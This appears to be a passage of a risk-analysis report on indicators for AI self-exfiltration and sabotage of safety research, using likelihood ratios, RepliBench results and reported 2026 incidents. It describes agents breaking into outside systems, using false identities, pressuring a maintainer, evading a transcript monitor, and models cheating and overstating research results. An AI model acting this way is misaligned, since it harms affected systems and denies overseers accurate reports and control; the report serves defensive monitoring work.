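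From start to end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned group. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. The answer to one of the best questions for 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown.

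Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Some adversarial collaborations are more productive. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and most of the rest found the question too complicated for a simple answer.

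A better explanation is that the two sides disagreed mainly about what happens after 2030. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Events in the next few years can't settle much of that disagreement. The institute adds that a question expected to close most of a large gap is unlikely to exist, because people who agreed on such a question would already disagree less.

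This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that indicators will settle the public argument about AI risk. It matters less for a developer, who wants to know whether an agent is taking the weights this month, because people who disagree completely about human extinction can still agree on what an unexplained transfer means.

The answer to the wider question also depends on how people respond to the warning. Experts in the conditional-trees study would have nearly doubled their estimate of extinction risk if AI had shut many people out of ordinary life, though the Forecasting Research Institute warned that only four to six experts had answered each question. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group would have *lowered* its estimate after a series of increasingly destructive incidents. The institute explained in a reply to a reader that the group mostly expected such incidents to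 make people take the danger seriously. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem if it refers to whether the scenario is under way rather than how it will end.

### Questions that events have overtaken

Most of these questions run until 2030 or later, but events have already made parts of several of them outdated. Four of the most informative have been open to the public since August 2024 in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting site Metaculus.

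The clearest case is a question about deceptive AI, which resolves "yes" if a leading developer publicly reports that one of its most advanced models behaved deceptively. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4, in a test before its release, had hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. On a literal reading, the condition was met four months before superforecasters gave it a 32% chance.

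The power-seeking question requires that a model do something on a list that includes hacking and manipulating people into acting for it, and that its developer then try to disable or destroy it. GPT-4's lie arguably met the first condition, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 clearly did. The remaining condition is the developer's reaction, and the question's wording doesn't make clear whether stopping a test run would count.

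The question about aligned AI required a model to average at least 90% on an exam covering 57 subjects, and required experts to consider that model aligned. The largest version of GPT-3 had scored 43.9% on the exam. Models have since passed 90%, but the second requirement is still unresolved.

METR's finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones, partly answers the METR question.

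The criteria that became outdated fastest were those that a benchmark or a single incident could satisfy. A question with alternative criteria is answered as soon as the easiest one is met. Before adopting an indicator, a developer should test it on past records. If those records would have triggered it, either the threshold is too low or something has happened that nobody noticed.

Forecasters also expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to an earlier tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred. This is a reason to doubt their estimates of how soon an event will happen, but it doesn't test their judgements of what the event would mean.

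### Early signs and specific signs

Earlier observations in the copied-model scenario give more warning but are less specific to it than later ones. The figures are invented, and the last column assumes a starting probability of 1%.

| Observation | Time before the weights are gone | Seen in real attempts | Seen otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test finds that the model can install itself on a new server | Months | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 1.2% |
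| An agent's account gains access to the weights for no recorded reason | Weeks | 60% | 5% | 12 | 11% |
| A large transfer goes to an unapproved address | Two hours | 50% | 1% | 50 | 34% |
| An unknown server gives the same answers as the developer's model | None | 30% | 0.01% | 3,000 | 97% |

Early signs have many innocent causes because most of the conditions for a disaster also occur in ordinary work. For example, agents install software and receive new permissions every day. Observations with almost no innocent explanation appear only after most of the scenario has happened.

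The experts in the conditional-trees study also found later events more informative. The events for 2050 and 2070 would on average remove 5.9% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with only 0.63% for the 2030 events. The superforecasters rated the two periods about equally informative, so the evidence is mixed.

A developer can respond to an early sign with something easy and reversible, such as withdrawing the unexplained permission, and save disruptive measures for more specific signs. It can also make an early sign more specific by adding a second source of data. If matching new permissions against approved work requests explained nine in ten of the innocent cases, the 5% would fall to 0.5%, raising the ratio to 120 and the probability to about 55%. The sign would still appear weeks ahead.

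Occasionally a developer can create an indicator that is both early and specific. For example, it could place a decoy file in the weight store that no approved program has any reason to open. An agent that opened the file would trigger an alarm before moving any real weights. A routine security scan that reads every file would trigger the same alarm until someone excluded the scan.

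## First worked scenario: a model copies itself out and keeps running

A model self-exfiltrates when it causes a copy of its own weights to leave its developer's control. In the example tree, such a copy runs for 30 days only if the weights leave the network, the agent finds computing power, and shutdown fails.

For a shutdown to fail, a copy has to survive both ordinary interruptions, such as a machine restart or an unpaid bill, and people's attempts to stop it. Testers can measure a model's ability to survive interruptions, called persistence, long before any copy exists.

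### Tests of the separate steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench, a benchmark of 20 evaluations that measure the skills involved. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of them over time, covering four abilities: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it and persisting there. Some tasks require the model to pass the identity checks that financial services use, or to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

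The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on these 11 tasks. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%, but the benchmark was not yet saturated. The five best models of the third quarter of 2025 did well at the stages that involve getting money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. The tasks are simplified, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or would try to.

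Success rates for single steps are a poor guide to the whole sequence. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time at each of four stages, and each try is independent. Its chance of completing all four without a failed try is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. With up to three tries per stage, its chance of passing each stage rises to 94%, and its chance of completing the sequence rises to 77%. A model can therefore often fail at individual steps and still usually complete the sequence, provided nobody reacts to its failures. About five in six of those successful sequences would include at least one failed try, so refused requests, rejected sign-ups and crashed installations are some of the most useful things to log.

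The 2025 scores probably understate what today's models can do. In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend. Assessments from 2026 still place most of the difficulty in the late stages. METR's finding that a rogue deployment would not be highly robust fits this pattern. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic likewise judged that keeping an escaped copy self-sufficient and undetected would take skills near or beyond that model's limits, though Anthropic has since built stronger models.

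Tests of the early stages are becoming less useful as warnings because agents have now completed parts of those stages on live services without being told to. For example, testing whether a model can open an account adds little once agents have opened real accounts under false identities.

Newer tests measure what models are willing to do. In one that Anthropic published in September 2026, a model gets an ordinary software task that it can't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment where it runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Claude Mythos 5 in 59% and Claude Opus 5 in 15%. Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried. This is encouraging, but the sandbox and everything outside it were simulated, so the rates could be too low or too high. A model that recognises a simulation may behave better because it expects an observer, or worse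 because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

### Whether a model would try

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate themselves spontaneously. The institute based that assessment on models from 2025 and earlier.

The April risk report treats self-exfiltration as one of six pathways to serious harm and grades the factors that make each less likely or less damaging. For self-exfiltration, Anthropic rated the model's lack of propensity and the limited damage an escaped copy could do as "moderate". It rated monitoring and the security of the weights as "weak", so the case for low risk depended more on Claude not trying to escape than on anyone being able to stop it.

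Anthropic thought a model would most likely try to copy itself out as an extreme workaround for an obstacle in a long, difficult task. In security tests that summer, agents took harmful actions to get around obstacles but didn't try to copy themselves. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

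The April report also argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, which would give monitors more than one chance to catch it. Suppose a model has many opportunities to attack, and whether it attacks at one doesn't affect whether it attacks at the others. Anthropic calculates that even at the attack rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, there would be about a 63% chance of either no attack or at least two.

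The 63% is less reassuring than it looks because it includes a 37% chance that no attack happens at all. When there is at least one attack, a second follows only about 42% of the time, and even less often at lower attack rates. For self-exfiltration, one successful attempt may be enough. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring after the fact leaves a gap in which a fast attack, such as the theft of weights, can be very damaging.

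### Who holds the records

Each precursor would leave different traces, and several organisations would hold them.

| Precursor | What a defender could see | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Requests to read them, approvals and refusals | Developer |
| Transfer | Volume of outgoing data by account and destination | Developer, and sometimes its cloud provider |
| Money | Payments, including any from the developer's own accounts | Developer, bank or payment company |
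| New accounts | Sign-ups and identity checks | The company where the agent opens the account |
| Computing power | Use of chips that matches no approved job, and new rentals | Developer for its own chips, cloud provider for rented ones |
| Persistence | Unexplained restarts, repeated rentals and remote-control software | The owner of each machine |
| Failure of shutdown | Time between a request to stop a server and its stopping | Developer and hosting companies, with nobody holding the full list of copies |

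A developer can watch the first two precursors closely. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments and keeps central logs that software searches for anomalies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company has since reduced how many human and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and has set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. A control that refuses a request can also log the refusal, which can alert the developer to the attempt.

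Limiting transfer speed adds lead time. At 100 megabits per second, the one-terabyte model in the earlier example would take about 22 hours to copy out, ten times as long as at one gigabit per second. An alarm set at 50 gigabytes would go off after 67 minutes, about 21 hours before the transfer finished. A running monthly total would help catch slower transfers.

Anthropic designed its protections for the weights to stop most outside attackers and unsophisticated insiders. These protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders", defined as those who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An agent that works on those systems is in much the same position, and according to the April report, Mythos Preview occasionally receives relatively sensitive internal access. A developer should therefore count access requests from agents' accounts separately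 from those by employees.

Unexplained use of computing power is harder to notice. Anthropic relies partly on its chips being valuable enough that some employee would likely investigate unwanted use. Fewer employees could notice a high volume of unwanted traffic to its models. Anthropic rates this kind of monitoring as weak.

A separate case supports that rating. A few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the access path stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip came in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, but an agent with a similar key might also have gone unnoticed.

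Once the model has copied its weights out, other companies hold most of the useful records. A bank may have a record of the payment, a cloud provider of the rental and an email company of the new account, but none of them can normally see the others' records. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection depends on evaluations before release and monitoring by developers, with limited independent checking. It recommends that governments improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources. Cloud providers would be especially useful partners because every copy needs hardware to run on, and a large model needs many expensive chips.

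### Agents on real systems in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic and AISI disclosed cases in which agents acted on real outside systems during security tests. The agents' task was to find hidden data by breaking into a simulated network. Anthropic had told its agents in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left it open. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

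| Agent | Precursors that appeared | What recorded them | When people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Administrator access to an outside system, stolen credentials and settings changed to make access easier | Transcript | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Access to a real company's credentials and user data | Transcripts | 24 July 2026 |
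| Claude Mythos 5 | Attempts to get money and a phone number, new email and software-registry accounts, and use of a security company's credentials | Transcript, and the registry's security system | The registry removed the software within an hour; Anthropic found the incident on 24 July 2026 |
| Internal Anthropic research model | Access to an outside system, where it left a remote-control script | Transcript | 24 July 2026 |
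| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI, 25–28 July 2026 | Accounts under false identities, attempts to manipulate people, and accounts left for later agents to reuse | Network monitoring and transcripts | 28 July 2026 |

Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching 141,006 old test runs after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. The search missed the January incident, which was discovered in August while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

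The evidence of the January incident had therefore existed for about seven months before anyone examined it. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its April risk report that it logged most evaluations but that its automated monitoring did not cover most of them, which is "recorded but not examined" on the coverage scale.

AISI noticed much sooner because its security team was monitoring network traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an alert on the morning of 28 July flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, the earliest on 25 July. Those 10 runs were nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

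In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring because no real-time monitoring had been set up for the evaluation itself. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure across that summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring.

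#### Lead time in the Mythos 5 incident

In the Mythos 5 transcript, the agent reached the internet at action 30 of 1,881. It spent several hundred actions looking for an email provider, a phone number and money, and published its malicious software at around action 1,400. The software ran on 15 outside systems, which Anthropic believes all belonged to security companies checking new software. Anthropic reports that each run in its four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the actions were evenly spaced, an alarm on the first unexpected connection would have left at least seven hours to prevent publication.

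Anthropic later tested some of its monitors on the first three incidents. One, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When the monitor was given only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. But it flagged the internal research model's actions only when it was also given the written reasoning. A developer should therefore run the monitor both with and without the written reasoning, along with an alarm on network connections that doesn't depend on interpreting the transcript.

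Anthropic's new real-time monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Catching it was a fairly easy test, since the company built the monitors after the first incidents came to light. Unlike transcript review, they can block an action before it runs.

#### Obstacles as an early sign

Several of the agents left the intended task after getting stuck. The internal research model's target shut down after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task did not work. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules.

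It is therefore worth watching for an agent that keeps working after its task has become impossible, which a program can do by checking whether the target is still running. Giving the agent a way to stop may also help. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run from soon after its target went down and offered it a penalty-free way to end the task, the model quit within four turns every time. When the replay started later, with the model already considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. Some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior.

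The Institute for Security and Technology identifies three conditions that these incidents shared with the Hugging Face break-in: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a path to the internet. A tester can check all three before starting a run.

#### No sign that weights left

Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in the first three incidents, and that the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. For the other cases, we infer that no weights were copied out. The January agent worked in the same partner's environment, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents. AISI found that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's systems. Outside testers normally use a closed model through its developer's service, so the weights were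 probably never on AISI's machines.

The incidents are therefore evidence about the skills and behaviour a copy would need after leaving, such as getting accounts and gaining access to outside machines. They provide almost no evidence about whether a model would take its own weights if it could reach them.

Some observers also doubt that the incidents reveal much about propensity. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The programmer Simon Willison (2026) similarly found the attacks in AISI's tests unsurprising because the agents had internet access and their developers' cyber filters were off. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, took the incidents more seriously because similar behaviour had appeared in models from several developers, despite strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

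An agent that seeks money and accounts may be preparing to run a copy of itself, but Mythos 5 sought them to complete an exercise. Suppose 60% of real self-exfiltration attempts would involve some unsanctioned action on an outside system. In a test like AISI's, where 21% of Mythos 5 runs contained one anyway, the likelihood ratio would be only about 3. Such an action would be much stronger evidence of self-exfiltration in ordinary office work, where it should be far rarer. A developer should therefore estimate the ratio separately for each setting, but should stop the agent in either setting, because the action may be harmful whatever its purpose.

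### Ten indicators

The grades below are judgements based on public statements. They describe Anthropic in autumn 2026 unless the table lists a different holder. Grades for cloud providers are the least certain because these companies may check their records for billing or fraud without looking for escaped models. The lead times are rough estimates of the time until the weights leave, unless the table gives another endpoint.

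| Indicator and unit | Who holds the record | Lead time | Coverage grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication tasks that a model completes, by stage (%) | AISI | Months | Measured and examined now |
| Agents' requests for the weights that the system refuses or that match no approved work (per week) | Developer | Days to weeks | Measured and examined now |
| Data leaving the weight store for unapproved addresses (gigabytes per account per day, with a monthly total) | Developer | Two hours to a day, depending on the speed limit | Measured and examined now |
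| Unexpected internet connections from test environments (per 1,000 runs) | Developer or outside tester | Hours, until harm to an outside system | Measured and examined now, since August 2026 |
| Time an agent keeps working after its task becomes impossible (minutes) | Developer or outside tester | Hours, until harm to an outside system | Measurable but not measured |
| Attempts to get accounts, phone numbers or money outside the task (per 1,000 runs) | Developer | Hours to days | Measured and examined now, for most internal use |
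| Chip use that matches no approved job (hours per week) | Developer | Days to weeks | Recorded but not examined |
| New customers who rent many chips and fail a repeat identity check (per week) | Cloud provider | Up to 30 days after the weights leave, to stop the copies | Recorded but not examined |
| Time to start a new copy minus time to shut one down, in a drill (minutes) | Developer and hosting companies | Months | Measurable but not measured |
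| Copies on other people's machines that answer no outside requests (number) | Nobody | Up to 30 days after the weights leave, to stop the copies | No known measure |

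## Second worked scenario: AI sabotages research on AI

An agent that takes its own weights has to move a large file, and a log can record the transfer. An agent that sabotages research deliberately degrades work that people asked it to do, and it may leave no trace except a wrong result. A testable version of this scenario might read:

> By 31 December 2027, an AI developer has released a new model after safety tests that its previous model largely designed, ran and wrote up. The previous model deliberately weakened the tests without any person telling it to, and the tests missed a dangerous fault. Staff reviewed and approved the results. The new model helps to run several power grids for ninety days before anyone finds the fault, and by then the operators can't switch the model off without long blackouts.

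Records would show most of this, but not whether the model acted deliberately. Two people with the full logs could agree that the tests were weak and that the developer relied on them, and still disagree about whether the model had weakened the tests on purpose.

### Five conditions

The grid operators would depend on a faulty model only if the developer had first trusted the tests. Before that, reviewers must have missed the problem, and the AI doing the research must have been able to cause it without an obvious failure. Earlier still, that AI must have had a reason to cause the problem and done enough of the work for its errors to matter.

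- T: people rely on safety research that a model has spoiled on purpose (A AND B AND C AND D AND E)
  - A: AI leads at least one task that could change the result
  - B: the model has a reason to spoil the work (B1 OR B2)
    - B1: it has a lasting goal that the research threatens
    - B2: it picks up such a goal during the task
  - C: it can spoil the work without an obvious failure (C1 OR C2)
    - C1: it introduces an error
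    - C2: it does less than it could
  - D: review misses the fault
  - E: people act on the result before anyone repeats the work

The same tree fits a model that degrades its successor's training, if one replaces the safety tests with the training run.

The developer has more direct control over E than over the other four conditions, because it can refuse to act on an important result until somebody has repeated the work. B is the hardest to observe. Within B, B2 is harder to observe than B1, because a goal that appears only in certain tasks may never appear in a test.

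### How much of the research AI does

A measures exposure, or how much damage sabotage could do. Its likelihood ratio for sabotage is about 1, because a trustworthy model would produce the same figures as a sabotaging one.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Code is an imperfect measure of research, so in September Anthropic added an index of how far AI has automated its research and development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of agent oversight and of how the company allocates computing power.

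The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. At the lowest level AI plays no part in a task, and at the highest it works entirely alone. At the second-highest level, which Anthropic calls AI-led, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of the measured work entirely alone.

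Claude can lead at least one task in most projects even if its overall share of tasks is modest. Suppose a safety evaluation involves 20 tasks, any of which could spoil the result, and Claude leads each task with the same probability. The chance that it leads at least one is 18% if that probability is 1%, and 99.8% if it is 26%. If the other four conditions together had a probability of 0.3%, the probability of T would have risen from about 0.05% to 0.3% in six months with no change in the model's goals. AI-led tasks probably cluster in certain projects, so the real increase is likely to vary between projects.

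The index has two weaknesses as an indicator for this scenario. The headline figure doesn't separate safety research, which matters most here, from other work. The index also relies on Claude's judgment. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Claude investigated how staff had carried them out, and a separate instance of Claude graded the level of automation. An indicator of exposure to a model should not depend entirely on that model's judgment. People could check the grades with little effort by regrading a random sample of a few hundred tasks.

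#### METR's assessment of the pace

Faster research gives people less time to find a sabotaged result before the next model depends on it. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to estimate how much research there had sped up. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models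 lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If contributions add up, a doubled pace would mean that about 40% of current progress depends on this extra help. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers reported "signs of life". A person is therefore still involved where sabotage of a successor would do the most damage, but this helps only if that person checks the work.

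Outsiders can't verify the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR itself lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

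Outsiders also can't reliably follow the pace by watching releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate. The acceleration becomes clear only with the internal models included.

Partway through the investigation, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The check would have been only a rough guide, since safety research usually needs less computing power, but it would have given outsiders some idea of how much safety work there was to sabotage.

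### What risk reports have tested

In a sabotage evaluation, testers typically give a model an ordinary task and an opportunity to spoil it, then record whether it does and whether a monitor detects it. If they instruct the model to spoil the task, the test measures ability, which corresponds to C and D in the tree. If they leave the choice to the model, the test measures propensity, which is evidence about B. Developers combine these results with what they know about their monitoring and security to estimate the overall risk.

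Anthropic published a trial version of such an estimate in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as used inside and outside the company that summer, posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR both reviewed the report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its reviewers received drafts with and without redactions, so they could see what the public version left out.

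A report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR reviewed the first version and a revision dated 3 March. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. But neither Anthropic nor METR then knew about the January break-in by an early version of the same model. Even with full access to a risk report, a reviewer can judge only the evidence that the developer has found.

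METR was more critical of how Anthropic assessed the automation of research, which is the exposure side of the problem. In May, METR (2026) concluded that this part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. The report also left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could fully automate it.

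By August the task-based tests had also become uninformative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best tests. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and treated a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

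METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For anyone tracking exposure, an estimate of 1.97 with its uncertainty would have been much more useful than a statement that the figure was below two.

As exposure grows, the case for low risk has to depend more on the model having no reason to sabotage research and on reviewers catching any sabotage. Reviewers only have time to read a small share of transcripts. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the highest-priority ones, or one in 2,000, go to a person. A poorly designed experiment is unlikely to be among those 50, because it looks much less dangerous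 than an agent using stolen credentials.

### Sabotage, error and cheating

Suppose a reviewer finds a safety test that missed an obvious fault. The model may have weakened the test on purpose, misunderstood the task, or taken a shortcut because a finished test earns a better score than an honest report of failure. The code, results and write-up could be the same in all three cases.

An experiment by Epoch AI shows how common the shortcut is. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which a model has to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the model had never seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to do everything from finding an idea to analysing the results.

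GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers adjusted for how much it slowed training and excluded improvements outside the task. Claude Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models overstated their results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them. Both also exaggerated how new their methods were.

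Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, had similar faults. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding that method but didn't acknowledge it. Claude Fable 5.1's main claimed novelty was a change that had contributed little.

There is no sign that any of these models was trying to hold back AI research. The transcripts show that Fable 5 and Sol knew the repeated runs would inflate their scores, so Owen and Bye think cheating for a good score is the likely explanation. They can't tell how much of the behavior was intentional, how much was confusion and how much was incoherent, even though they had access to the models' written reasoning, which may not always be so revealing.

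For an analyst looking for sabotage, these are all innocent explanations, and they greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose a model sabotaging research overstates its results in 90% of its write-ups. If other models do so in only 5% of theirs, the likelihood ratio is 18, and one overstated write-up raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to about 15%. If other models do so in 60%, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to about 1.5%. Owen and Bye's results suggest that the second case is closer to the truth for difficult research, although a handful of write-ups can't establish a rate.

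When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Its estimate of how long a software task the model could complete depended heavily on how it counted the cheating. In its documentation for the model, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

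METR also thinks that the prompts in a test can affect how often a model cheats. The innocent rate may therefore change whenever the developer changes its instructions to agents, even if the model stays the same. The developer should measure the rate again after each change. Otherwise, extra cheating caused by a badly written prompt could be mistaken for the start of a sabotage campaign.

### What could tell them apart

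#### Repeating the work

Having someone else repeat the work is the most direct way to find a spoiled result. It would have exposed the inflated scores in Epoch AI's test, because a method that did well by luck usually does worse when run again. A second copy of the same model is a poor choice, since it may make the same mistakes for the same reasons. A model from another developer is better, and a person is better still if the result is important enough to justify the time.

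Developers don't have the resources to repeat every result. If a model has spoiled 20 AI-led results and the developer repeats a random 10% of all AI-led results, the chance of repeating at least one spoiled result is 88%. If the model has spoiled only one, the chance is 10%. Random repetition therefore works well against widespread sabotage but will probably miss a single well-chosen act. The developer should also repeat every result on which a release decision depends.

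Repeating the work reveals errors but not their causes. After a few months, though, the pattern among the errors the developer has collected can be more informative than any single error.

#### Errors that favour one direction

Honest mistakes in safety tests should sometimes make a model look safer than it is and sometimes more dangerous, while sabotage should mostly make it look safer. Suppose a developer finds 12 important errors in its safety results, and at least 10 of them made a model look safer. If innocent errors went each way equally often, at least 10 of the 12 would make the model look safer about 2% of the time. If a saboteur's errors made the model look safer 90% of the time, this would happen about 89% of the time, giving a likelihood ratio of about 46.

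But innocent errors in safety tests probably don't make the model look safer and less safe equally often. Most careless mistakes cause a test to miss a fault rather than report one that isn't there. If three-quarters of innocent errors made the model look safer, the same split would occur 39% of the time without sabotage, and the ratio would fall to 2.3. The developer needs to know how often ordinary errors make the model look safer before it can infer anything from the direction of the suspicious ones.

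A model under pressure to finish may also cheat for a good score by reporting that it found no problems, which can look like sabotage. To distinguish the two, a developer could plant faults in some test systems and reward the model for finding faults. Cheating would then tend to produce false alarms, while sabotage would still produce missed faults. This works only if the model can't tell the planted cases from real ones.

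#### Safety work and other work

A model that wanted to undermine safety research would have little reason to spoil unrelated work, so a higher error rate on safety tasks than on other tasks of the same difficulty is some evidence of sabotage. However, it is hard to match tasks for difficulty. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that recent agents have made progress where success is easy to verify, whereas AI research can be much messier. Safety research includes many questions without a clear answer, so an honest model may well do worse at it. The developer should compare tasks that are equally easy to check, such as two bug fixes in similar code, one in a safety test and the other in a billing system.

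The comparison also needs many tasks. With 200 of each kind, error rates of 18% on safety work and 10% on other work would differ by a little more than twice the standard error, which is suggestive but could still be chance. If the model spoiled only one safety task in a hundred, the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance.

The three approaches support one another. An error is considerably more suspicious than an inflated score if an independent team confirms it, it makes a model look safer, and similar errors don't appear in comparable non-safety work. This still doesn't prove intent, but a developer can withdraw the result and reassign the work without knowing whether the error was deliberate.

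### Indicators and their lead times

When a model exfiltrates itself, the moment its weights leave is a convenient, cautious endpoint for measuring lead time. Sabotaged research has no equivalent moment, because people can still withdraw a result after relying on it, though this gets harder as more work builds on it.

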